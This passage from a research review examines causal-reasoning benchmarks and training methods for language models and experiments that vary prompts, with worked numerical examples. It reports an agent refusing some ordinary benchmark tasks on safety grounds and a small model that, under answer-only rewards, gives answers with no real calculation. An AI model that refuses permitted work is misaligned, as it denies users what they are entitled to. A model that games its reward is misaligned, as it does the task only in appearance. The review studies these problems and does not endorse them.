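All three language models used reasoning. On collider bias questions, a shortcut based only on the wording always gives the right answer, but two of the three models often missed it. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the models did well even though the random forest's shortcuts were useless. Letting the models reason also raised their overall scores by 9 to 15 points, as we would expect if they were calculating something.

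The models may have learned subtler patterns that the random forest can't detect. The results on collider bias also count against the view that these models are dependable causal reasoners, since every introduction to the subject covers the principle. But given the table, the shortcuts Clarke and colleagues identified are unlikely to explain all of the models' success. "Causal parrot" seems to describe the small models that depended on familiar words better than it describes the reasoning models.

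Clarke and colleagues suggest that researchers keep question generators secret, or at least compare language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. Researchers could also make the task more like a real analyst's work.

### Estimating effects from data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an AI agent a story, a table of data and a question. The agent can write and run programs but has no internet access. Each story is based on a structural causal model that the agent never sees. The researchers sample the model's graph and functions, generate the data from it, and use it to calculate the correct answer. A language model writes the story, and a checking procedure compares it with the graph.

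In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The agent has to name the variables it must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation, or report that the data can't determine the effect.

The subsidy is an instrument, like the drug assignment in the CLadder question about sisters. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but this requires extra assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. CausalDS doesn't make these assumptions, so it counts the average effect as not identifiable. An agent that recognises the instrument and applies the textbook formula gets such questions wrong.

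We can sometimes determine an effect despite an unmeasured confounder. Suppose farmers' skill affects both how much fertiliser they use and their harvest, but fertiliser increases the harvest only by adding nitrogen to the soil, and skill has no direct influence on nitrogen. If we measure the nitrogen, we can work out how fertiliser changes it and how it changes the harvest, then combine the two to find fertiliser's effect on the harvest. Statisticians call this the front-door method, and because it works here, the agent should give an answer.

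To make estimation harder, many of the tables replace important variables with several noisy measurements of each. The true values appear in only a few rows, which the agent has to use to work out how the measurements relate to them.

Scoring depends on the type of answer. Yes-or-no answers, categories and decisions to abstain are right or wrong, and the pass rate is the share that are right. For a single estimate, the error is its distance from the true effect τ, divided by 1 + |τ|. For a 95 per cent interval, the penalty is

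(width + 40 × distance by which it misses τ) / (1 + |τ|)

Suppose the true effect is 0.5. An estimate of 0.6 has an error of 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07. An interval from 0.4 to 0.8 contains the true effect and has a penalty of 0.4/1.5 = 0.27. A narrower interval from 0.55 to 0.65 misses it by 0.05 and has a penalty of (0.1 + 2)/1.5 = 1.4, so the scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. The overall score is a weighted average of the failure rate, the numerical errors and the errors on questions that ask for a set of variables or arrows, so lower is better.

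Leban and colleagues tested twelve agents three times each on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions based on published research, and the hard exam has 200 tasks, most of them with very noisy data. The table shows some of these agents. The last two columns give pass rates on the hard exam for stories with an instrument and for those that allow the front-door method.

| Agent | Overall score, realistic exam | Overall score, hard exam | Instrument | Front-door |
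|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 0.73 | 100% | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.96 | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 0.64 | 83% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 77% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 82% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 1.59 | 38% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam with a pass rate of 96 per cent. It also had the highest pass rate on the hard exam, 90 per cent, but came fourth because its intervals were poor. Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks on the realistic exam by refusing some tasks on safety grounds. The researchers had excluded stories from the hard exam that triggered such a refusal in a trial run.

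Across all agents and attempts at the realistic exam, 606 of the 612 causal graphs reconstructed from the stories were perfect. The stories state the causal relations openly, so reconstructing the graphs mainly tests reading comprehension. The agents differed much more in deciding whether the data could answer the question. In the cases on the same exam where GPT-6 Astra abstained or should have abstained, it made the right decision 96 per cent of the time. No other agent scored above 73 per cent, and the most common mistake was to claim an answer that the graph doesn't support.

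The last two columns of the table are the most interesting evidence in the study. An agent that refuses to answer whenever there is an unmeasured confounder will do well with instruments and badly with the front-door method, and GPT-5.5's results look like this. An agent that always answers will have the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did well on both, so neither simple rule can explain their results. They apparently distinguished between graphs in which an unmeasured confounder prevents an answer and graphs in which it doesn't. (The front-door figures omit most numerical estimates, which have their own score, but include cases where an agent wrongly refused to give one. They therefore make agents that refuse too often look worse than a plain count of tasks would.)

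A model could still do this by recognising standard patterns. The graphs come from a catalogue of textbook structures, sometimes joined together, and the model could have learned from textbooks which of them permit an answer. Human analysts do much the same. Leban and colleagues report stable results when they changed only the story and the variable names, so the specific words don't seem to matter much. A simple baseline, such as Clarke and colleagues' random forest, would help show whether CausalDS has shortcuts of its own.

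Even the best agents were bad at judging their own uncertainty. On both exams, their 95 per cent intervals for average effects contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred in about the right place but too narrow.

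## Experiments in training language models to reason causally

Researchers can also try to improve a model's causal reasoning by training it on causal problems. They can generate unlimited problems by inventing causal models and computing the answers, but a high score after such training may not show that the model reasons better. Fine-tuning on CLadder questions, for example, apparently taught models the test's shortcuts. Testing a trained model on problems that differ from its training examples is more informative.

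Some researchers also hope that such training will make models easier to understand. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that better causal reasoning would let people trace the causal relationships behind an output and correct mistakes. In experiments so far, training has mostly made models more accurate, and only some methods have also made the models' answers easier to check.

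### Learning rules from short chains

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model the rules of causal inference directly. One rule is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This always holds in the type of causal model they assume. Each training example consists of a graph described in words, a question about two of its variables and the answer, as in "K causes P. P causes R. Does K cause R? Yes." Training rewards the model only for the final "yes" or "no".

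The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 175,000 examples with three to six variables each. They then tested it on larger graphs, where it had to apply the rule more times in a row than in any training example.

Variety in the training examples mattered because, if all the chains run forwards, a model can answer correctly just by checking which variable the text mentions first. The researchers therefore reversed some arrows at random in about a quarter of the examples. On a test with reversed arrows, shuffled sentences and nine variables, the model trained on these examples scored 76 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a model trained only on forward chains and 90 per cent for GPT-4 without special training. On graphs with branches and 12 variables, the better of the two small models scored 68 per cent.

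This is a real generalisation from short chains to longer ones, but the skill isn't specifically causal. Examples with "is taller than" in place of "causes" would teach much the same thing.

The second rule, d-separation, is more central to causal inference. It is used to determine from a graph when knowing one variable makes two others independent and when it makes them correlated. For example, knowing whether the ground is wet makes rain and careful walking independent, while collider bias is a case of correlation. On branched graphs, the small transformer's accuracy on this rule fell from 70 per cent with five variables to about chance, 52 per cent, with 12. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80 and 67 per cent respectively.

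Vashishtha and colleagues also tested fine-tuned Llama models on Corr2Cause, which asks whether causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations. Training on transitivity raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. But the published figures imply that only about 15 per cent of the conclusions in the test are valid, so always answering "no" would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The model trained on transitivity was right 70 per cent of the time, and only 28 per cent of the conclusions it accepted were valid. Training on d-separation raised the F1 score only to 0.20, even though this rule connects correlations to graphs.

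On CLEAR, another test of d-separation, accuracy rose from 60 to 70 per cent on yes-or-no questions and from 33 to 50 per cent on multiple-choice questions. (The paper's introduction gives the starting score on yes-or-no questions as 30 per cent, but its results give 60.) The scores are all consistent with a test of as few as 30 questions of each kind, in which case the gain on yes-or-no questions would be three questions.

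This method doesn't make a model easier to interpret. The trained models answer "yes" or "no" without showing how they applied the rule.

### Replacing events with letters

Training can also aim to stop a model from relying on familiar words, as many small models did on CLadder. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, distinguish the events E that a question mentions from its logical structure S. Both affect the wording of the question X, but the answer Y depends only on the structure:

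E → X ← S → Y

In a model's training text, however, certain events tend to occur with certain answers, so the model can guess an answer without working out the structure. Gui and Ji want the model to predict

P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(Y | s) P(s | X)

where the sum runs over the possible structures and the events no longer matter. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three worked examples, finds the events in a question and replaces them with numbered placeholders. "Husbands set the alarm", for instance, becomes "symbol 1 = 1".
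2. A program checks that no event has kept its name, and repeats the first step if one has.
3. The program replaces each placeholder with a random capital letter. The letters differ from question to question, so the model can't learn to associate a letter with an answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the rewritten questions, rewarding it for reproducing both the written reasoning and the answer.

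New questions go through the first three steps before the model sees them.

Gui and Ji trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on questions with ordinary stories. They then tested it on questions with ordinary stories, stories that contradict common sense, and stories with nonsense words. Besides CLadder, they used PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

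| Test | Training examples | Events in the questions | Ordinary | Against common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 100 | Named | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CLadder | 100 | Letters | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| CLadder | 90% of the data | Named | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CLadder | 90% of the data | Letters | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | Named | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | Letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
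| PrOntoQA | 90% of the data | Named | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 90% of the data | Letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

On PrOntoQA the letters clearly help. Without them, the model remains unreliable when a story contradicts common sense, even after a lot of training. On the causal test, they help only when training examples are scarce. The shortcuts in CLadder also still work after the rewriting, since a model can compare the first two probabilities even when the events are called B and K. High scores with letters therefore don't show that the model has learned to use the causal graph.

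The small model never receives the original names, so a user knows that its calculation didn't depend on them. The user can also check the rewriting by comparing the list of letters with the question. But GPT-4o-mini does receive the names, and the method doesn't explain its output. Nor does it make the fine-tuned network any easier to interpret.

### Rewarding correct answers

Both methods described so far train a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

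*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each problem gives a whole causal model, consisting of a graph of ten yes-or-no variables and all the probabilities, and asks for the probabilities of one variable after an observation, an intervention, or an observation followed by a hypothetical intervention. The task therefore requires calculation but no knowledge of the world. Having the whole model also makes interventions easier than observations, because an observation requires reasoning backwards from effects to causes.

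The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 questions at one level, and tested them on causal models that were not in the training data. For each training question, a model made 32 attempts. The reward for an attempt was

r = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (score for the format)

and training strengthened the attempts that earned more than the average. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to produce the correct numbers immediately, without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the training and test questions were from the same level. The untrained models were allowed to reason.

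| Level | Parameters | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 billion | 7 | 36 | 26 |
| Observation | 7 billion | 19 | 40 | 57 |
| Observation | 32 billion | 59 | 48 | 78 |
| Intervention | 3 billion | 16 | 56 | 50 |
| Intervention | 7 billion | 51 | 58 | 90 |
| Intervention | 32 billion | 89 | 70 | 97 |
| Counterfactual | 3 billion | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 7 billion | 7 | 15 | 14 |
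| Counterfactual | 32 billion | 11 | 18 | 16 |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training only where the untrained model could already solve a fair share of the problems. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and a model that almost never succeeds produces few of them.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the supervised models couldn't reason before answering. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy on interventions rose to 76 per cent, so the written reasoning accounts for about half of the gap between supervised fine-tuning (58 per cent) and reinforcement learning (90 per cent). Its accuracy on observations stayed at 40 per cent, so reinforcement learning kept its whole advantage there.

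The models seem to have learned mostly to calculate carefully with probabilities. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on observations, it scored 88 per cent on interventions, almost as high as a model trained on interventions.

The counterfactual scores depend heavily on which questions are included. The table excludes questions whose answers hardly changed when the observation or intervention was ignored, leaving 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual questions. After reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 16 per cent on those 712 questions but 73 per cent on the full set, so including the easy questions would have made it look fairly competent at counterfactuals.

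One way to solve the hard counterfactual problems is to draw a second copy of the graph for the hypothetical case and give it the noise inferred from the first. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to do this in a sample of the solutions, and explaining the method in the prompt didn't help. The same models did much better on small counterfactual problems from CLadder that involve no chance. The largest got 99 per cent of those right even before training. The difficulty therefore lies in inferring the noise and adding up many possibilities, not in the idea of a counterfactual.

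Training also changed what the models wrote. The researchers had another language model, o4-mini, classify samples of 80 solutions. On the hardest intervention questions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that eliminated variables a few at a time rose from 40 to 98 per cent. The share with a mistake in the derivation fell from 85 to 48 per cent. A researcher checked 30 such judgements and agreed with 25. The solutions written after training are easier for a person to follow and correct.

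In the smallest model, by contrast, the share of intervention answers that contained no real calculation rose from 36 to 80 per cent. The reward depends only on the answer and its format, so a model that calculates badly can score higher by guessing and explaining nothing. Even when a model writes a clear and correct derivation, it may not have used it to reach the answer. *CRoS* (2026) proposes an additional reward to address this problem.

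### From calculations to word problems

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, used similar methods on problems in English. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 3,500 problems of seven types, including average effects, indirect effects and the probability that one event was necessary for another. Its score on CaLM, an existing test, rose from 27 to 93.5 per cent. With supervised training on worked solutions, the score was 70 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 55 per cent.

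The comparison with o3 favours the trained model, because the researchers built their training problems by the same procedure as the test. The one full example they print also has a questionable answer. "Appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been less likely, but the official answer is "yes", because the solution subtracts the high-congestion probability from the low-congestion one instead of the reverse. If the test follows the same convention, o3 would be marked wrong for answering such questions as written. On problems of this type, o3 scored 30 per cent and the trained model scored 90 per cent.

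The tests with altered problems are better evidence. When the researchers removed the instruction that names the type of problem, the accuracy of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 31 for the supervised model, which had apparently relied on the instruction to choose a formula. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) similarly reports that supervised training on counterfactual questions about computer code did not help with new code structures or with counterfactual maths problems, while reinforcement learning on code alone helped with both.

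Chen and colleagues also deleted two necessary facts from each problem and told the models to say if information was missing. The best model did so 86.5 per cent of the time. However, the description suggests that every problem in this test was incomplete, in which case a model that always said information was missing would have scored 100 per cent.

### Writing the causal model as a program

A language model can leave the calculations to other software. Programs such as DoWhy, which Chen and colleagues used to prepare their worked solutions, can determine from a causal graph which variables to adjust for, so the language model only has to supply the right graph. It can also write a complete structural causal model as code, which can be run to answer questions about interventions.

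In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested how well a language model with 7 billion parameters can write a program that reproduces the causal structure of a source. One source was Asia, a model of lung disease, written as tables of probabilities. The language model got the structure right in 69 of 100 attempts when it wrote the program all at once, and in 84 when it added one variable at a time. For a scoring system that doctors use to judge the severity of strokes, written in ordinary language, adding one variable at a time raised the number from 20 to 52.

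Such programs can also supply training data. Astorga and colleagues had GPT-5 write causal models with nonsense names and up to ten variables. A language model with 3 billion parameters then tried to predict the results of interventions and counterfactuals, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that the programs confirmed. To succeed, it had to predict every variable correctly. Its accuracy rose from 15 to 39 per cent on new causal models with nonsense names, and from 18 to 31 per cent on causal models with medical content, which it had never trained on. GPT-5.5 scored 45 and 61 per cent, respectively.

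Training on these programs improves accuracy but leaves the network as hard to interpret as before. Having the program compute the answer does more for interpretability, because a user can read the rule for each variable, change one and rerun the program, and the answer always follows from the rules shown. The language model may still have written the wrong rules, as it did in 16 of the 100 attempts at Asia, but a person who knows the subject can find a missing cause in the code.

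## Experiments that change a prompt and measure the response

Researchers can study a trained language model by changing the prompt and comparing the responses. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the method works on commercial models too. The main difficulty is that changing one feature of a text almost always changes others.

### One model, two prompts

Unlike a doctor with a patient, a researcher can try both versions of a prompt on the same model, each in a new conversation so that the first can't influence the second. The responses still vary because the model picks its tokens at random. To reduce this variation, researchers can average over many runs or lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

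Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, used paired prompts to measure how politeness affects response length, which matters to companies that pay by the token. They took real ChatGPT prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the polite ones bluntly and the blunt ones politely. They then sent both versions to GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of zero. Across 15,961 pairs, responses averaged 483 tokens for the polite prompts and 496 for the blunt ones.

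That is a difference of about 12 tokens, but Alavi and colleagues estimate the effect of politeness at 14 tokens for a fixed prompt length. The polite prompts were two tokens longer on average, and each extra prompt token went with about one extra response token. A company that wants to know what happens when its staff add "please" should use 12, because adding "please" also makes the prompt longer.

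Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the polite versions and people wrote most of the blunt ones, because about 79 per cent of the original prompts were blunt. If the model gives shorter responses to its own tidy wording, some of the 12-token difference is due to that wording rather than politeness. One could check this by having GPT-4 Turbo reword the prompts without changing their tone.

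### Comparing an edit with neutral rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every experiment of this kind needs such a check. To change a patient's gender in a medical question, a researcher has to edit the text, for example by swapping the pronouns or adding the line "patient gender: female". The model may react differently to each version, so "the effect of gender" has no single value. Statisticians call such an intervention ill-defined.

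Their solution is to compare the edit with changes that shouldn't matter. In their main baseline, a language model paraphrases the prompt, changing about the same share of its tokens as the edit does. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

Comparing the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase can change the conclusion. In a test on 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 per cent of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead.

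Suppose a model answers 500 questions about whether a patient should see a doctor. Swapping the patient's gender flips 60 answers (12 per cent), and neutral rewording, which should make no difference, flips 50 (10 per cent). Only the extra 2 percentage points suggest that gender matters more than wording. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is also about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher who ran only the first test might report that gender affects 12 per cent of the answers.

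But counting flips ignores their direction. Suppose that in all 60 cases the model sent the man to a doctor and told the woman to stay at home, while the flips from rewording went 25 one way and 25 the other. The model would clearly be biased against women, even though the two counts are almost the same.

Yang and colleagues used their baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They asked two Llama models whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the writing more hesitant or more colourful. Measuring the change in the answers in five ways gave 120 tests in total. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five were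 of colourful writing with the smaller model.

An edit's effect needs to be compared with the effect of paraphrasing as well as with the model's own randomness. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger change than repeated runs of the same prompt did, but 12 of those 14 changes could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. The size of the edit also matters. Increasing the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 per cent raised the smaller model's rate of flipped answers on the question about managing at home from 6 to 14 per cent.

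The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time, far more often than after paraphrasing. The method can also detect weak effects that have a consistent direction. In another experiment, models read short biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn an even chance into 38 per cent. But the models were usually so confident that this hardly ever changed the answer. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

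None of the 120 medical tests measured whether the changes favoured men or women, so they could have missed a consistent bias towards either. They also used only 100 cases. If some paraphrases changed the meaning of a case, the baseline was too high. Yang and colleagues accept that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. They have shown that the earlier evidence for gender bias in these models was weak, but the models may still be biased.

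### Adjusting for what else the edit changed

Researchers can also try to measure what else an edit changed and adjust for that, instead of comparing the edit with a neutral one. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) study this approach for features that a language model represents internally. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They then strengthen one feature while the model writes, to produce versions of a text with more or less of that feature. A social scientist could show these versions to readers and ask how civil each one seems.

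Strengthening one feature usually affects others too. Suppose making messages more polite also makes them 10 words longer on average. Readers' ratings rise by 2 points for politeness and by 1 point for every 10 extra words. Polite messages then score 3 points higher than blunt ones, although politeness itself adds only 2.

One remedy is to compare polite and blunt messages that are otherwise alike. Researchers often match texts using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content and style. But the embedding also represents politeness, so polite and blunt messages never have matching embeddings. In Feldman and colleagues' data, embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether the feature being studied was strong or weak in a text, and controlling for the full embedding gave badly biased estimates.

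They therefore subtract from each number in the embedding the part that the treatment predicts, and control for what remains. They prove that the error is then at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups of texts after the adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome depends on those features.

In simulations with a true average effect of 5, this method was much more accurate than controlling for the full embedding. But Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, so the differences that their adjustment removes did not affect them, although those differences might affect outcomes with real readers.

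In the politeness example, subtracting the average length of polite messages from the length of each polite message, and doing the same for blunt ones, removes the 10-word difference from the controls. But readers still saw the longer messages, so the estimate remains 3 points instead of the correct 2. This 1-point error is within the theorem's bound of 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 points. The adjustment is safe only if strengthening the feature changes little else that readers care about, and in that case a simple comparison would also be nearly right.

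### Estimating prompt effects from past records

Companies that use language models often have records of earlier prompts and how well the responses worked. These records cost nothing extra, but nobody assigned the prompts at random. If people write more elaborate prompts for harder tasks, task difficulty is a confounder that makes elaborate prompts look worse than they are.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, propose to solve this with double machine learning, a method from economics that uses two predictions to remove confounding. Let x describe the query, z the features of the prompt and Y the score of the response. The method has three steps:

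1. Train a model to predict the score from the query alone. Call the prediction m(x).
2. Train another to predict the prompt's features from the query. Call this e(x).
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values and estimate how the two remainders are related:

Y − m(x) = θ(x) · (z − e(x)) + ε

Here, ε is noise and θ(x) is the effect of the prompt's features, which may vary by query. The estimated gain from using a prompt with features z instead of a baseline with features z₀ is θ(x) · (z − z₀). To prevent the two predictors from fitting the noise in particular records, the researchers train them on one part of the data and compute the remainders on another.

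In this invented example, the only feature is whether the prompt contains a worked example. Half the queries are easy and half are hard. People include a worked example for 20 per cent of easy queries and 80 per cent of hard ones. Without a worked example, the model answers 80 per cent of easy queries and 30 per cent of hard ones correctly. With one, it answers 90 per cent of easy queries and 40 per cent of hard ones correctly.

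In the records, prompts with a worked example succeed 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50 per cent of the time, and prompts without one succeed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70 per cent of the time, so worked examples seem to do harm. Adjusting for query difficulty reverses this result. For easy queries, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the expected value of the feature (1 with a worked example, 0 without) is 0.2. For easy queries with a worked example, subtracting these expected values leaves 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 for the score and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the feature. Dividing 0.08 by 0.8 gives the correct effect of 0.1. The other three combinations of difficulty and prompt type give the same answer.

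This works only if the description of the query captures everything that influenced both the choice of prompt and the score.

Chen and colleagues represented queries and prompts as embeddings, each compressed to between 10 and 40 numbers. They compared double machine learning with a model that predicts the score from the query and the prompt. The table shows how well each ranked prompts by their actual scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The researchers then used the causal estimates to search for a good prompt for each new query. The last three columns show the percentage of correct responses from Qwen2.5-14B with a simple human-written prompt, the best competing method, and the new method.

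| Task | Ranking by simple prediction | Ranking by double machine learning | Person's prompt | Best competitor | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.044 | 0.061 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Drawing charts | 0.098 | 0.128 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Data analysis | 0.135 | 0.151 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 65.3 |

The new method came first on all three tasks, but by small margins. The margin on maths was two problems out of 300, and the data analysis test had only 90 queries. All the ranking scores are also close to zero, so neither kind of estimate is much use for predicting which prompt will work best for a particular query.

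Removing confounding is also unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers built their own data by running every prompt on every query, such as 201 prompts on 185 maths problems, rather than using a company's records. Hard and easy queries therefore got the same prompts, so difficulty could not confound the comparison. Subtracting the expected score may have helped simply by removing some of the variation between queries. The study shows that the procedure works about as well as other ways of finding prompts, but records in which people chose their own prompts would be a better test of its main purpose.

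The estimates also explain little to a user, because the features of a prompt are unnamed combinations of numbers from an embedding. Chen and colleagues checked whether these combinations match recognisable properties of prompts. The first combination had a correlation of 0.18 with how strictly a prompt constrains the answer. They call this correlation strong, but the two share only about 3 per cent of their variation.

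### Which edits help and which do harm

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) use features that people can name to study prompt optimisers, which are programs that repeatedly revise a prompt to improve a model's score on a test. Their main data are 2,095 revisions by the optimiser DSPy. For each revision, they recorded the change in accuracy and used GPT-4o's ratings to determine whether any of 12 features, such as clarity or irrelevant information, had increased. They also searched the added text for set phrases.

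An optimiser doesn't revise prompts at random, so the researchers estimated how likely each kind of edit was, given the earlier prompt's length and accuracy and other known facts. They then gave more weight to the less likely revisions, which makes prompts with and without the edit more comparable.

After correction for the large number of tests, four results remained significant:

| Edit | Type of task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
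|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant information | Following a sequence of steps | −6.0 |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Following a sequence of steps | +6.2 |
| Added instructions such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

Gong and Wen describe these results as associations and don't claim that the edits caused the changes. Optimisers tend to add instructions after a prompt has failed, and the records don't fully capture that history. Optimisers also make several edits at once, so separating their effects would take further experiments or a causal graph of the features.

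Some of the results are fragile. The loss from added instructions came mostly from one of the two maths tests, where the unadjusted difference was 28 points, compared with 2 points on the other. Gong and Wen also checked GPT-4o's ratings against simple counts, using the number of words as a stand-in for irrelevant information. They treat the two measures as agreeing on multi-step tasks, but longer prompts were associated with higher accuracy and irrelevant information with lower accuracy.

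Researchers can directly test whether the wording of a prompt affects the response, which they can't do with most records of past events. For example, they could make two copies of a few hundred maths prompts, add "make sure to explain your reasoning" to one copy of each and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other, and compare the responses. Records of past prompts and responses can help them choose which edits to test.

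### What a particular response would have been

All the effects so far are averages. A user may want to know about one response, for example whether a chatbot would have given the same advice if she had left out her age. If the model runs at a temperature of zero, she can delete her age and run the prompt again. Otherwise, the answer depends on how one treats the randomness in sampling, and researchers disagree about that.

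Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat the randomness as the noise in a structural causal model. To choose a token, the model draws a random number u_t for every token t in its vocabulary and picks the one with the highest value of

log p_t + u_t

where p_t is the token's probability. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its probability p_t. To find out what the model would have written under another prompt, one keeps the random numbers, computes the new probabilities and picks the winners again. This is the usual recipe for a counterfactual.

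The program has to store the state of its random number generator while it writes the original response. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to avoid this by working out which random numbers could have produced the finished text.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the random numbers depend on how the model happens to be programmed. If the program takes them from the clock, the answer to "what would it have said?" may depend on when it ran. Beckers proposes to treat the choice of token as truly random, so that there are no underlying random numbers to hold fixed. The original response then carries no information about how the model would have responded to the other prompt, and one can find the counterfactual by running the model on that prompt, which requires only access to a chatbot.

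A model with a two-word vocabulary shows how the accounts differ. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 under the original prompt. The table shows the probability that it would have answered "yes" under another prompt.

| Chance of "yes" under the other prompt | Noise held fixed, original answer "yes" | Noise held fixed, original answer "no" | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
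| 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the other prompt makes "yes" more likely. An answer that was "yes" under the original prompt stays "yes" with the same random numbers, so Chatzi and colleagues would say that the answer would certainly have been "yes", while Beckers would put the probability at 0.7. In the second row, "yes" wins under the original prompt in 0.6 of all cases and under both prompts in 0.3, so half of the "yes" answers would have stayed the same.

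The two accounts give the same averages. In the second row, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as for a fresh run. So no collection of responses can show which account is right, just as no data could show how luck worked in the vitamin pill example. But with a language model, we can know exactly how the program draws its random numbers and still disagree about whether they should count.

Whether to hold the noise fixed can reasonably depend on the purpose. Doing so is convenient for a user who wants to change a character's name in a story and keep the rest as similar as possible. In an experiment by Chatzi and colleagues, changing "Captain Lyra" to "Captain Maeve" left the first part of a story unchanged but changed the ending. Beckers points out that similarity is a drawback when we want to explain a response by finding a small change to the prompt that would have made a large difference.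 Holding the noise fixed makes such changes harder to find.

Holding the noise fixed also saves computing time, whichever account is right. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on the same questions this way and reached the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples than separate random numbers required. The same holds for comparing two prompts: in the second row of the table, the variance of the difference between the two answers is 0.45 with separate random numbers and 0.21 with shared ones, so an experiment would need fewer than half as many runs to measure the average effect equally precisely.

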